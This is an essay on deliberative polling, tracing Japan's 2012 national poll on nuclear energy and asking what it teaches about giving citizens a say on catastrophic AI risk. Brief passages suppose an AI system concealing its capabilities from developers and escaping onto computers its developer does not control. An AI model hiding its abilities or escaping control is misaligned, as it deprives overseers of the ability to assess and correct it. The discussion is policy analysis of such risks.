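# Deliberative Polling on Nuclear Energy and Its Lessons for Public Input on Catastrophic AI Risk

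## How a deliberative poll works and why governments try it on dangerous technologies

A few technologies carry a small chance of a very large disaster. Ministers, regulators and the companies that own the technology have usually decided how much of that risk a society will accept in return for the benefits. A deliberative poll is one practical way to try giving ordinary people a part in the decision and to see whether they can do it well. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give its members balanced reading, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. They want to learn people's considered judgement, meaning what people think after they have had information, opposing arguments and time.

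Deliberative polling is a response to faults in the two usual ways of consulting the public. An ordinary opinion poll can reach a sample that looks like the country, but most people in that sample have hardly thought about the question. Political scientists call this "rational ignorance", and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* uses the term for the problem the method should solve. One person's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so people have little reason to spend an evening reading about reactor safety. As a result, their answers can be flimsy. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) cites a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same question two years apart. The pattern was close to what one would see if a small group never changed its mind and a much larger group answered at random.

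Public hearings and written comments have the opposite fault. The people who take part care about the subject, and some know a lot about it, but they are self-selected. A hearing on a reactor can fill with the utility's supporters and its committed opponents while everyone else stays home. James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, and his co-authors argue in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) that self-selected participants are likely to be unrepresentative and undeliberative.

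### The steps of a deliberative poll

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994. Its subject was crime, and later polls have kept its basic design.

The poll began with a random survey of 869 British voters, 74% of those the interviewers set out to reach. This first survey records what people think before anyone tries to inform them. It also gives the organisers data on people who later decline to attend the deliberation, so they can check whether those who do attend are different.

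The interviewers then invited everyone they had questioned to a weekend event. They offered £50, a good hotel with expenses paid, and a chance to appear on television and put questions to politicians. A little over a third, 301 people, came. Self-selection can return at this step, so the inducements are meant to attract people who would never give up a weekend for politics alone. Luskin and colleagues concede that the 301 selected themselves but report that they closely resembled the full sample. Readers of later polls should look for the same check, on opinions as well as age and sex, because a group can match the census and still lean to one side on nuclear power.

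A sample of 300 people can be enough to represent a country, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is at most about 1/√*n*. With 300 people that is roughly 6 percentage points either way, whether the country has five million inhabitants or a hundred million. The formula covers only random sampling error, not the bias that arises if the people who accept the invitation differ from those who refuse.

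Before the event, participants receive a briefing booklet that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each, since people left to themselves mostly read what they already agree with. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, Fishkin (2019) argues that an advisory committee with members from opposing camps should supervise the booklet, because a slanted text would undermine the rest of the process. The invitation itself also leads many participants to start following news on the subject and talking about it at home weeks ahead. Some organisers therefore add a survey on arrival (T2) to those at recruitment (T1) and at the end of the event (T3). Comparing the three shows how much participants' views changed during preparation and how much they changed at the event.

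Participants do most of their work in small groups. In Manchester, they spent about half of their eleven working hours that way. The organisers randomly assign people to groups, usually of ten to twenty, because most people discuss politics with others much like themselves. A trained moderator makes sure each group hears the competing arguments, without hinting at what he or she thinks.

Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. The participants therefore decide what needs explaining, whereas officials decide this in most consultations. In Manchester, participants spent three hours with experts and two with members of parliament from the three main parties. It is much harder for a Labour voter to avoid listening to a Conservative in a conference hall than at home.

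At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again. They don't have to agree or negotiate a joint statement. The organisers publish the results from before and after, and the difference between them is the main finding. To be confident that the event caused the difference, they also need a control group of people who answer the same survey at the same times without deliberating. The Manchester poll had none, so news stories during those weeks could have changed some opinions. Later polls have often included one. An American poll on climate and energy in 2021 had 962 participants and a control group of 661.

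Fishkin adds that the event should be part of a decision process in which its conclusions have real consequences. This makes the mandate important. The mandate is what the commissioning authority promises, before the event, to do with the result.

A government reading the final percentages is seeing the views of a hypothetical public that has done the reading. The percentages also depend on the fixed list of choices put to participants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the result as reflective opinion on constrained options, which seems to me to capture both its strength and its weakness.

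Whoever chooses the options put to participants partly determines the result. The method's reputation also calls for some caution. According to Stanford University, every poll so far has gathered a highly representative sample and produced dramatic changes of view, but this account comes from the inventor's own centre, which collects fees from the trademark. A large change of view does not prove that a poll was good, and Fishkin does not count it as a criterion of success.

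### Juries, assemblies and referendums

A deliberative poll is one kind of mini-public, a small body of randomly selected citizens who meet to deliberate. *Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė, 2020) compares the main kinds of mini-public for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, using 289 cases that public authorities commissioned.

| Kind | Average number of people | Average meeting time | Result |
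|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey answers, before and after |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days, spread over about 11 months | Detailed joint recommendations |

The deliberative poll is the only one of these with enough participants for its percentages to be a useful estimate of national opinion. By the same rule of thumb as before, a vote in a jury of 34 has a margin of error of about 17 points. A jury or an assembly has to persuade through the reasons in its report, but its members have more freedom. Assembly members can commonly ask for more witnesses and information, and they write their own recommendations, including ones that nobody in government had thought of. Česnulaitytė considers the deliberative poll very rigid by comparison, with no room for participants to influence the process. That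 is a drawback for a new technology, because the right options may not have been proposed yet.

In a referendum, every voter can take part and the result often settles the matter, but voters don't have to learn about the issue first, and campaigners have a strong incentive to mislead them. A deliberative poll gives a better-informed answer, but its participants are unelected and a government can usually ignore the result. The two can be combined, as in Mongolia, where a 2017 law requires parliament to convene a deliberative poll before it considers a constitutional amendment. Parliament may then pass the amendment by a two-thirds vote or send it to a referendum.

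### Risks that experts cannot settle alone

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a harm that people judge unlikely in any one year but that still matters for the decision because it would be so large and perhaps irreversible. A reactor accident that spreads radiation over a populated region is the standard example. Estimating the danger requires estimating the probability of each possible accident and the damage it would do.

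In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) explained why the first number, the chance of a catastrophe, is so hard to get. Engineers draw a tree of everything that could go wrong, put in the known failure rate of each part, and calculate the chance of a catastrophe, which might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because they are so small and because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way of failing. Nor can anyone check them by experience, since a thousand reactors would have to run for ten thousand years before we could expect even one such accident. He called such questions "trans-scientific" because they are questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer.

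Even if the chance were known to be exactly one in ten million, no measurement could show whether that is low enough, because the answer depends on what people value and what they would give up. Weinberg wanted scientists to answer the questions science can answer, formal hearings with opposing witnesses to deal with the remaining factual questions, and politics to decide where people disagree about values. In practice, these questions are hard to separate. In *Science and Its Limits* (1986), he observed that a scientist who thinks nuclear power is evil is likely to read ambiguous data on radiation and leukaemia differently from one who has spent a career making reactors work. That is a good reason to question opposing experts in the same room.

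Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intentions. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a biological weapon, or an autonomous system might escape the control of the people running it. People disagree about whether this risk is also *low-probability*, and their disagreement is harder to settle than the one over reactors. Weinberg's engineers had test records for valves and control rods, but AI developers have to prepare for abilities that their systems do not have yet, and a capable system might conceal what it can do.

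AI also requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and so far the companies have largely made it themselves, with very little say from the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies in which twelve AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve documented a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may consult more widely than they suggest.

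AI experts also seem unhappy with companies setting the limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51–78% of them agreed that third parties should do it. A third party could be a regulator or a standards body, though, so this result doesn't necessarily support giving the decision to citizens.

### From a magazine article to government policy

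Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'* (1995). He drew on ancient Athens, where panels of citizens chosen by lot had to approve new laws, and on George Gallup's opinion polls. Stanford University now counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Academics ran most of them as experiments, and Česnulaitytė found only 14 by 2020 that met the OECD's criteria, which include a commission from a public authority. Mini-publics of all kinds are more common in government, and the OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 733 between 1979 and 2023.

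Governments tend to turn to deliberative polls when the ordinary political process is stuck, as it can be over nuclear power after an accident. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* reports that in 2011 Japan's government wanted a national discussion that would get past the standoff between supporters and opponents of nuclear power. The government held a deliberative poll in August 2012. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) quotes Fishkin, who described it as the first in the world that a government had ordered to help it make a major national decision.

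## Four views on asking the public about catastrophic risks

Whether other governments should do what Japan did depends on what ordinary people can add to a decision about disaster. Some political scientists want considered public judgement to guide the decision. Others, among them the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, would rather trust statistical evidence and the officials who use it. Some sociologists of science doubt that citizens gain much influence when authorities invite them to take part. A newer proposal would give the public some tasks but not others.

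### Considered public judgement should guide the decision

Fishkin defines democracy by four conditions. According to Salon (2025), which interviewed him about his book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, a government reflects the will of the people when it includes everyone on an equal basis, the choice is meaningful, people deliberate about it, and the result affects policy. Ordinary opinion polls don't involve deliberation, and most consultations don't affect policy. Moscrop (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, summarises Fishkin's larger claim that people can govern themselves wisely when they get the chance. According to Political Science Now, Fishkin adds in the same book that deliberation could counter extreme partisanship and the manipulation of public opinion if it were frequent and widespread, which would take far more than one weekend with a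 few hundred people.

For a dangerous technology, the argument builds on Weinberg's point that how much danger to accept is a question of values. A reactor engineer has no more authority over that question than a fisherman who lives beside the plant, and the people who would suffer the harm have the best claim to answer it. Most of them have never studied the matter, so the nearest available substitute is the answer of a random sample of people who have studied it. This last step is the easiest to challenge, because the people outside the sample never agreed to let it speak for them.

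Random selection also makes it hard for interest groups to pack a process with their supporters. Japan for Sustainability (2012) recounts that some Japanese industry organisations were criticised for sending the government thousands of identically worded letters on policies they opposed. According to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, speakers who favoured the largest proposed nuclear share at the government's 2012 public hearings on energy turned out to work for the nuclear industry. By contrast, if an industry employs 1% of the population, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of its employees, however strongly people in the industry feel. Lobbyists can still try to influence whoever writes the briefing booklet or draws up the options, so random selection protects only the choice of participants.

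Advocates of citizens' assemblies argue the same for AI, where private companies make many of the decisions. OpenAI's independent board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, takes his return as proof that executives have the final say in decisions that affect billions of people. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, lists as open questions which values should underlie the rules for AI and who should choose them.

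Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, noted that when Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus testified to Congress about AI, both asked for a new government agency and neither mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly to agree on boundaries for AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies to turn these into policies. The United Nations would commission the process, but other groups would design and run it.

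In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore still preferred in-person assemblies but doubted there was time for them. She would begin by using the AI companies' own chatbots, which could reach hundreds of millions of people with the same questions in a single week. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then test the draft by deliberating with one another online. If time allowed, national and local assemblies, followed by a global one, could amend or replace it. The statement would not be enforceable in court. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose violation still damages governments' reputations.

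She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have slanted values. The fast first stage also drops random selection, which removes much of the protection against lobbying, and the companies with the most at stake run the consultation.

### Experts and elected governments should decide

The case for limiting public input on catastrophic risks rests partly on psychology. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply the harm by its probability. If one chemical gives a gruesome cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and another gives it to 1 in 200,000, banning the first prevents twice as many cancers. People should therefore be willing to pay about twice as much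 to ban it, but Sunstein doubts that they would.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, the researchers vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in water and asked people what they would pay to eliminate it. The amount was the same when the risk was ten times as high. In the other, people said how much they would have to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. The amount was the same whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

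Recent events distort judgement further, because people think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall examples. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade, and he lists nuclear accidents among the dangers that provoke this response. By his reasoning, August 2012, seventeen months after Fukushima, was a bad time to ask the Japanese public about reactors. The same habit can make people complacent. People on a flood plain that hasn't flooded lately are far less likely to buy insurance, and the public might give too little attention to AI catastrophe because nobody has ever seen one.

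In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible policy will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. He doesn't think ordinary people are always wrong, and grants that they sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He also expects them to give more weight to probability when they can see the consequences of ignoring it. A balanced briefing booklet can show them those consequences, which favours deliberative polls. But he has also warned that group discussion often moves members towards a more extreme version of the view most of them already held.

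A footnote in *Probability Neglect* limits Sunstein's criticism to harms whose probability someone can estimate. Where nobody can, he allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case and follow what economists call maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Weinberg doubted that engineers could produce trustworthy probabilities even for reactors. For loss of control over advanced AI there are no past catastrophes to count, so an expert who dismisses public fear can't appeal to statistics as a toxicologist can. Maximin doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or fears that a rival state will build it first, sees a terrible worst case in holding back too.

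Accountability is a separate worry, because voters can remove a minister who gets a decision wrong but cannot remove the 285 participants in a deliberative poll. Japanese newspapers made similar objections in 2012. A July column in the Mainichi, reproduced by the blog Equality by Lot (2012), was titled *Japan’s energy future too important to be left to experimental polling method*. An August newspaper editorial, reposted by the blog srachai (2012), noted that supporters of zero nuclear power had outnumbered the others in the hearings, the written comments and the deliberative poll, but considered it too early to call this public opinion. It argued that people who speak at hearings or send in comments tend to want a nuclear-free future, and that only about 300 people had joined the poll's discussions. It also warned politicians against slipping into populism.

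The sample size is a poor objection, given the margin of error for a random sample of 300. The critics' point that those 300 people had agreed to come is stronger. Supporters of nuclear power also complained of haste, since the government published its programme on 29 June and opened the debate on 2 July.

Changing the rules partway through did further damage. After the trouble with industry employees at the hearings, the government asked power companies not to encourage their staff to apply to speak. In July another editorial on srachai (2012) attacked this request as a gag rule and a suppression of free speech. The request was meant to prevent packing of the hearings, but it gave opponents of the process a new reason to distrust it.

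A citizens' panel doesn't guarantee that the rest of the public will accept its decision. *Technical issues and engagement processes* (2023) reports a national survey of Americans on where to put nuclear waste. People's existing views of nuclear power seemed to matter more to their support for a panel's decision than their views of the process. This was true for both expert and citizen panels, so the finding doesn't support leaving the choice to specialists.

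Finally, a government can't give several hundred strangers the details of how an AI system might help someone build a weapon. An assembly that meets for eleven months may also find that the system it first considered is out of date. Officials with security clearance can see such evidence and act on it the same day. This is a good argument for a regulator with access to the evidence, but not for leaving the choice to companies, whose leaders voters can't remove.

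### Invited participation mostly lends legitimacy

Sociologists of science such as Brian Wynne in Britain and Ulrike Felt and Maximilian Fochler in Vienna start by distinguishing *invited* participation, in which an institution chooses the topic, format and questions, from *uninvited* participation, in which citizens organise themselves around their own concerns, often in protest.

These sociologists argue that governments usually consult the public late. By the time a government asks about a technology's risks, companies and ministries have spent years deciding what to research, which benefits to promise and which alternatives to drop, with hardly any public say. Citizens can then say only how much risk they will tolerate from a plan that is already under way. If they object to the plan, or to the people in charge of it, officials tend to treat the objection as a misunderstanding of the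 science. The sociologists think lay people can judge whether the promised benefits are worth having and whether experts exaggerate their own control, even if they can't check a reactor's safety calculations.

Fochler (2007), in *Participating in which Kind of Governance?*, recalls watching the first Austrian citizen conference on genetic data in 2003. The lay panel read out its questions, but the invited experts answered different ones. He then studied how Austrians talked about governing biomedicine, using focus groups and a series of round tables with genome researchers.

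In the groups on genetic testing, participants thought that economic interests steered the field and that no political body was strong enough to act on what they said. They feared that taking part would give those interests the legitimacy of a democratic procedure. The groups on organ transplants didn't want more public involvement either, but they thought the state already ran the system well and change might damage it. At the round tables, the scientists talked openly about animal experiments but refused to take responsibility for later uses of their findings, which many lay participants tried hard to discuss.

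Fochler worked with small groups in one country, and none of them was discussing a catastrophe. His material shows what participants suspected, which is weaker than evidence that anyone misused their contributions. It counts against the idea that people who decline to take part are apathetic, since nearly all of them approved of participation in general. He advises organisers to tell participants what the event is for and which decisions it will feed into, and to treat uninvited campaigns as part of the same system of government. Some participants were uneasy about standing in for "the" public and perhaps silencing others.

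More recent criticism also covers the organisations that promote mini-publics. An essay on the anthropology site boasblogs examines one of their networks, Democracy R&D, whose slogan is "We help decision makers take hard decisions and build public trust." According to the essay, the network offers governments more legitimacy and help with difficult policies without asking them to give up any power. It also distances itself from activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which has also campaigned for citizens' assemblies.

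Events in Japan in 2012 partly support this view. Protesters gathered outside the prime minister's office every Friday, and at the largest protest the organisers counted about 200,000 people and the police about 17,000. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* cites a former journalist on the prime minister's public relations staff, who believed that the protests made zero nuclear power a serious option for politicians. But the official process was more open than the sociologists' account suggests. Eight of the 25 members of the committee that prepared the options were outspoken critics of nuclear power, and they significantly influenced the options, though they disliked the framing of the final report. Campaigners on the committee had also suggested the deliberative poll. Some people worked both inside and outside the official process.

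Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, defends public participation from within technology assessment, the practice of advising parliaments and governments on the consequences of new technologies. He sees this advice as democratic, so he thinks scientists and politicians can't settle it between themselves and public participation is indispensable. One can accept this argument and still think most actual participation events are badly designed.

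### The public should have a bounded role

A government can give the public part of a decision. Xiyue (2026) is drawn to citizens' assemblies by a Quaker schooling in consensus and by the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. But in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue asks which parts of governing AI suit assemblies, and separates four tasks.

| Task | When it arises | Who does it |
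|---|---|---|
| Setting out values, including how much risk to bear | In advance | A citizens' assembly |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | During the incident | Specialists |
| Choosing an emergency response | During the incident | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Afterwards | A citizens' assembly |

If an AI system gets onto computers that its developer doesn't control, someone must find out how it got there and what it is doing. Xiyue gives several reasons for keeping an assembly out of that work. The work is urgent, while assemblies meet over long periods, and it requires specialised knowledge that their members usually lack. Sharing the details could also create new dangers, for instance by showing others how to repeat the escape. These reasons don't imply that citizens couldn't follow the basic facts.

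Who should choose the response is a harder question. Officials may have only hours to shut down a service that millions of people use, yet in a democracy they should act within limits the public has accepted. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set those limits beforehand. It might decide, for example, whether officials may cut off a data centre without a court order, and for how long. After the emergency, an assembly would judge whether everyone kept to the agreed norms.

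This division answers several objections by keeping secrets and urgent decisions away from the assembly and giving questions of value to people who have time to think about them. There is little evidence for it, though. Xiyue's main example is the French convention, which turned an emissions target into policy proposals while weighing what was fair. This supports the claim about values but provides no evidence on emergency limits or later review.

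The plan also assumes that an assembly can write down its values in a form that officials can apply. A limit such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance of mass deaths in any year" runs into Weinberg's difficulty, because nobody may be able to show whether a given system meets it. The specialists who diagnose an incident will largely decide which facts the reviewing assembly sees, and Wynne and Felt would expect this to concentrate power in the specialists' hands.

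Revel and Pénigaud question how firmly the results of such exercises should bind governments. They argue that a public has no collective will apart from the procedure used to find it, so a different procedure could reasonably have produced a different answer. They therefore oppose binding uses of the AI tools that now summarise public opinion, and would treat the output as guidance rather than a settled answer. If the same holds for assemblies, the limits that assemblies set should guide officials but remain open to revision, which would weaken the assurance Xiyue wants citizens to have.

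### Three disagreements and the evidence that would move each side

Fishkin and Sunstein differ on whether reading and discussion make people better judges of unlikely disasters. A change of opinion alone can't settle this. In 2015 the Science Council of Japan held a deliberative poll on high-level radioactive waste with 101 people recruited through an internet research company. Univ Journal reports that support for burying the waste deep underground rose sharply after the discussion. The increase doesn't show whether participants had weighed the chance of a leak or had simply come to trust the speakers.

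A sharper test would vary the probability. Organisers could give some groups a briefing that puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand a year, and give others the same briefing with a figure of one in a million. Both figures would be honest where experts disagree that widely. If both sets of groups reached the same conclusions, as the subjects in the arsenic experiment did, Fishkin's supporters would have to admit that deliberation does not correct probability neglect. If their conclusions diverged during the discussion, with the groups given the lower figure becoming more accepting, Sunstein's reason for setting aside ordinary people's judgement would be much weaker.

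Fishkin's dispute with the sociologists is about whether governments act on what they hear. Japan's next government dropped the phase-out goal within months. The sociologists can cite this as evidence that the invitation committed nobody to anything, while people who trust elected governments can cite it as a case of voters replacing one government with another, as they are entitled to do. We can learn more from cases in which the authority disliked the answer it had asked for. If governments usually followed such answers, and their successors kept to them, the sociologists could no longer say that participation mostly lends legitimacy. If governments followed only the answers they liked, Fishkin's condition that deliberation should affect policy would not be met, however good the discussion. The record will probably make governments look more responsive than they are, because a government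 that fears the answer can choose not to ask.

Even if deliberative polling has a good record on nuclear power, that record might not carry over to AI. Reactors stand in known places under national regulators, and their designs change slowly. AI systems work across borders, their developers keep much about them private, and Landemore wants to start online because she fears there is no time for anything slower. Those who expect the record to carry over can reply that citizens are asked the same thing in both cases, which is how much danger to accept for how much benefit.

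Giving the public a bounded role works only if its answers last long enough to be useful. Organisers could ask a sample of the public to set limits on a clearly described AI risk, then put the same questions to them and to a control group a year later, after new systems had been released. If the limits held, or changed for reasons participants could explain, sceptics would have a weaker case that AI changes too fast for the public to set rules in advance. If the limits changed with each month's news, Xiyue's supporters would have to convene assemblies far more often or let specialists set the limits too.

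## Japan's 2012 poll: what citizens were asked and what they concluded

When the tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011, Japan had 54 power reactors and a plan to build at least 14 more by 2030. Four months later, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that the country would reduce its dependence on nuclear power. A council of his ministers promised to decide how far and how fast through a "National Discussion". The deliberative poll of August 2012 was the part of that discussion meant to show what ordinary people thought after studying the question.

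### A year for the options, a month for the poll

The ministers began by appointing a committee to examine costs. It concluded in December 2011 that nuclear power cost at least 50% more than the official figure when accidents and government spending were included. It also thought that wind and solar power could compete on price under the right conditions. Three advisory committees then worked on the mix of energy sources, spent nuclear fuel and the climate. The ministers hoped to publish options in the spring of 2012, but the committees argued until early summer, and the options came out on 29 June.

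The questionnaire offered three options, according to the executive committee's *Report on the Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environment Options* (2012). The zero option meant abolishing every nuclear plant as early as possible, and by 2030. The 15% option meant gradually reducing the number of plants, with nuclear power still supplying about 15% of electricity in 2030. The 20–25% option meant keeping some nuclear power, but less than before. Nuclear plants supplied 26% of Japan's electricity in 2010, according to *The Japan Times*, so the highest option would have kept nuclear power's share close to its 2010 level.

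The middle option, a 15% nuclear share in 2030, was ambiguous. That is roughly the share that would remain if every reactor closed after forty years, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* (2012). The government left open what would happen after 2030, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power on an industry ministry panel had failed to agree. A person who chose 15% might have wanted a slow exit from nuclear power or a smaller industry that would last indefinitely.

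Officials expected the 15 percent option to win. A senior industry ministry official told the Asahi Shimbun, "If voters discuss the issue, opinions will converge on 15 percent." The anti-nuclear network e-shift also suspected it would and, according to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, complained that the menu of options was biased against the zero option and steered people towards the middle.

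The policy options took a year to prepare, but the poll had to be ready in about a month. On 8 June the government still hadn't decided what form the National Discussion would take. It advertised the contract for the poll on 22 June, and Hakuhodo, an advertising company, won it on 3 July. Two days later, at about three in the afternoon, Hakuhodo sent the telephone questionnaire to the outside experts and asked for comments by ten that night. The calls began on 7 July, two days before the first meeting of the executive committee, led by the political scientist Yasunori Sone of Keio University.

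The independent verification committee, in its *Verification Report* (2012), put the normal preparation time for a deliberative poll at six months or more. It blamed the government for the lack of time and thought work should have started in 2011. Sone and a colleague, Masaharu Yagishita, had each been preparing separately for an energy poll since the summer of 2011, which helps explain how they managed to hold this one.

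Most of the eight experts who advised on the briefing booklet thought the first draft, dated 13 July, was too poor to work from. Their committee met three times, with four of them attending the first meeting, four the second and two the third. The organisers posted the final 46-page version on 26 July, so participants had at most about a week to read it.

Five of the eight experts considered the booklet reasonably balanced. Kenichi Oshima, an economist, thought it was optimistic about nuclear power and critical of all the other energy sources. Junko Edahiro, an environmental writer, said it left out how many new reactors each option would need and how much nuclear waste each would produce, which most people would want to know before choosing. The verification committee also found the booklet very hard for lay people to read, but two-thirds of the participants said they had read all of it.

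### Who came

Callers dialled about 34,000 randomly generated landline numbers. After excluding businesses, unanswered calls and people who hung up before hearing what the call was about, the organisers were left with 12,048 people, of whom 6,849 answered the survey. They had originally planned 3,000 interviews, expecting one in ten interviewees to attend, for a total of 300 participants. A much smaller share agreed, because the invitation came at short notice in the holiday season and some people took the call for a telephone scam, so the callers carried on until 22 July.

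On 4 August, 286 people arrived at Keio University in Tokyo. One left early, so there are 285 sets of answers. The participants made up 4.2% of the people interviewed and 2.4% of the initial sample of 12,048. At the first deliberative poll, in Manchester, more than a third of those interviewed attended.

If the 285 participants were a perfect random sample of Japan, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. But only about 1 in 24 of the people interviewed attended, and they may have thought differently from those who did not.

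In *Lessons from Public Data on the Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environment Options* (2012), Taku Sugawara of the University of Tokyo compared the people interviewed by telephone with those who attended. Men were 47% of those interviewed and 67% of those who attended. The telephone survey included three quiz questions on energy, and 12% of people who got all three right attended, compared with 3% of those who got none right. People without a firm opinion were also less likely to attend. On the 20–25% option, 40% of those who stayed at home were neutral or gave no view, compared with 26% of those who attended.

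No participants came from Fukui, Ishikawa or Shimane, three prefectures that host reactors. The government had just restarted two reactors at Oi, in Fukui, a decision that drew crowds of protesters to the prime minister's office that summer. Sugawara attributed the absence mainly to travel time. Because reactors are in places with poor transport, he suspected that few participants from other host prefectures lived near one either.

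Using landlines also skewed the sample toward people in smaller households. Each household usually has one number, so a person living alone is five times as likely to get the call as a member of a household of five. Ordinary telephone polls correct for this by giving people in larger households more weight, but weighting cannot change who takes part in a face-to-face discussion.

In the telephone survey, 57% of women and 50% of men rated the zero option 6 or higher out of 10. Having too many men among the participants would therefore have lowered support for zero, but only by about one point. Self-selection had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Of all 6,849 people interviewed, 53.7% rated zero 6 or higher. Among the 285 who went on to take part, the figure in the same survey was 60%, before any of them had read the booklet. *First-Survey Results for Participants and Non-participants*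 also reports that 87% of participants rated safety as important, compared with 76% of those who stayed away.

The organisers defended their method by comparing it with the alternatives. In a presentation to the government's review panel, *Results of the Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environment Options* (2012), Sone pointed out that interest groups can mobilise people whenever an event is open to volunteers, and asked why Japan must not recruit its lay judges by open application. The organisers had also refused to adjust the sample by age, sex or region because random selection was their top priority. They discussed the shortage of women in the sample at length but did not find the cause.

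The verification committee found no sign that anyone had rigged the selection, but called random dialling a second-best method. The Cabinet Office normally draws its samples from the residents' register and sends interviewers to people's homes. Sugawara proposed using the register and the post next time, and holding the event in several cities. Both ideas seem sensible, but the organisers didn't have time for either.

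### Two days of questions

The participants divided into 20 groups of about 15. On Saturday afternoon they discussed safety, cost, stable supply and global warming as criteria for choosing energy sources. The booklet called these a "quadrilemma" because every source does badly on at least one. On Sunday morning they discussed the three options. In each session, a group talked for about 75 minutes, spent another 15 agreeing on a question, and then joined the others to hear four experts answer. Each person had about ten minutes to speak over the whole weekend.

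The organisers chose experts who disagreed. Saturday's speakers were Akira Yamaguchi, a nuclear engineer who wanted to keep nuclear power; Hitoshi Yoshioka, a historian of science and long-standing critic of it; Kazuhiko Ogimoto, an energy systems researcher who favoured a mix of sources that included reactors; and Hiroshi Takahashi of the Fujitsu Research Institute, who wanted to phase reactors out. On Sunday Edahiro supported the zero option, the journalist Yuko Sakita 15%, and the nuclear engineer Satoru Tanaka 20–25%, while the climate specialist Shuzo Nishioka hadn't endorsed any option. Each had about two minutes per answer.

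A researcher who observed the weekend for the verification committee later transcribed both plenary sessions and classified the questions. There were 51, because some groups asked two or three per turn. In 33 of them, groups wanted technical information. In the other 18, about a third, groups doubted the official figures, tried to find out where the experts themselves stood, or objected to the options.

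Until Fukushima, the official cost of nuclear electricity was 5.9 yen per kilowatt-hour, which left out government research budgets, subsidies to towns that accepted reactors, and accidents. The cost committee added these, and the booklet gave "9.0 yen or more". Nuclear power was the only source whose estimate had no upper limit, because nobody yet knew what Fukushima would cost. Group A asked whether the booklet's figure was really the true cost, and whether it covered waste disposal and decommissioning.

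Yamaguchi replied that the estimate did include decommissioning and was "the most accurate estimate that can be obtained at present". Yoshioka said it assumed every step would go perfectly, without accident or breakdown, so "we should not trust it". The audience laughed. Takahashi took a middle position, stressing that decontamination would go on for years and nobody could say what the total would be.

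All three experts accepted that the number was uncertain, but participants learned how differently people who knew the subject well would treat it. A booklet probably could not have taught them that. Several other groups also used the word *really* in their questions that day. They asked whether the earthquake itself had really done no damage to the Fukushima plant, and whether nuclear power really meant zero carbon emissions.

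On Sunday three groups asked whether the zero option was possible. The government had already spent a year preparing that option, so the groups probably wanted the experts to state their own positions. Edahiro said it was possible, with natural gas filling the gap. Tanaka considered zero by 2030 inappropriate as national policy but thought it could be reached in 40 or 45 years.

Seven groups questioned how the options had been set. One asked why nuclear power was still included after Fukushima, another why the target year was 2030 and not 2050. A third wanted an option below 10%. These questions got the poorest answers. Sone, who chaired both sessions, took several questions together to save time, and the experts tended to answer the technical part. The group that asked about 2050 never got an answer to its question, and the format allowed no follow-up.

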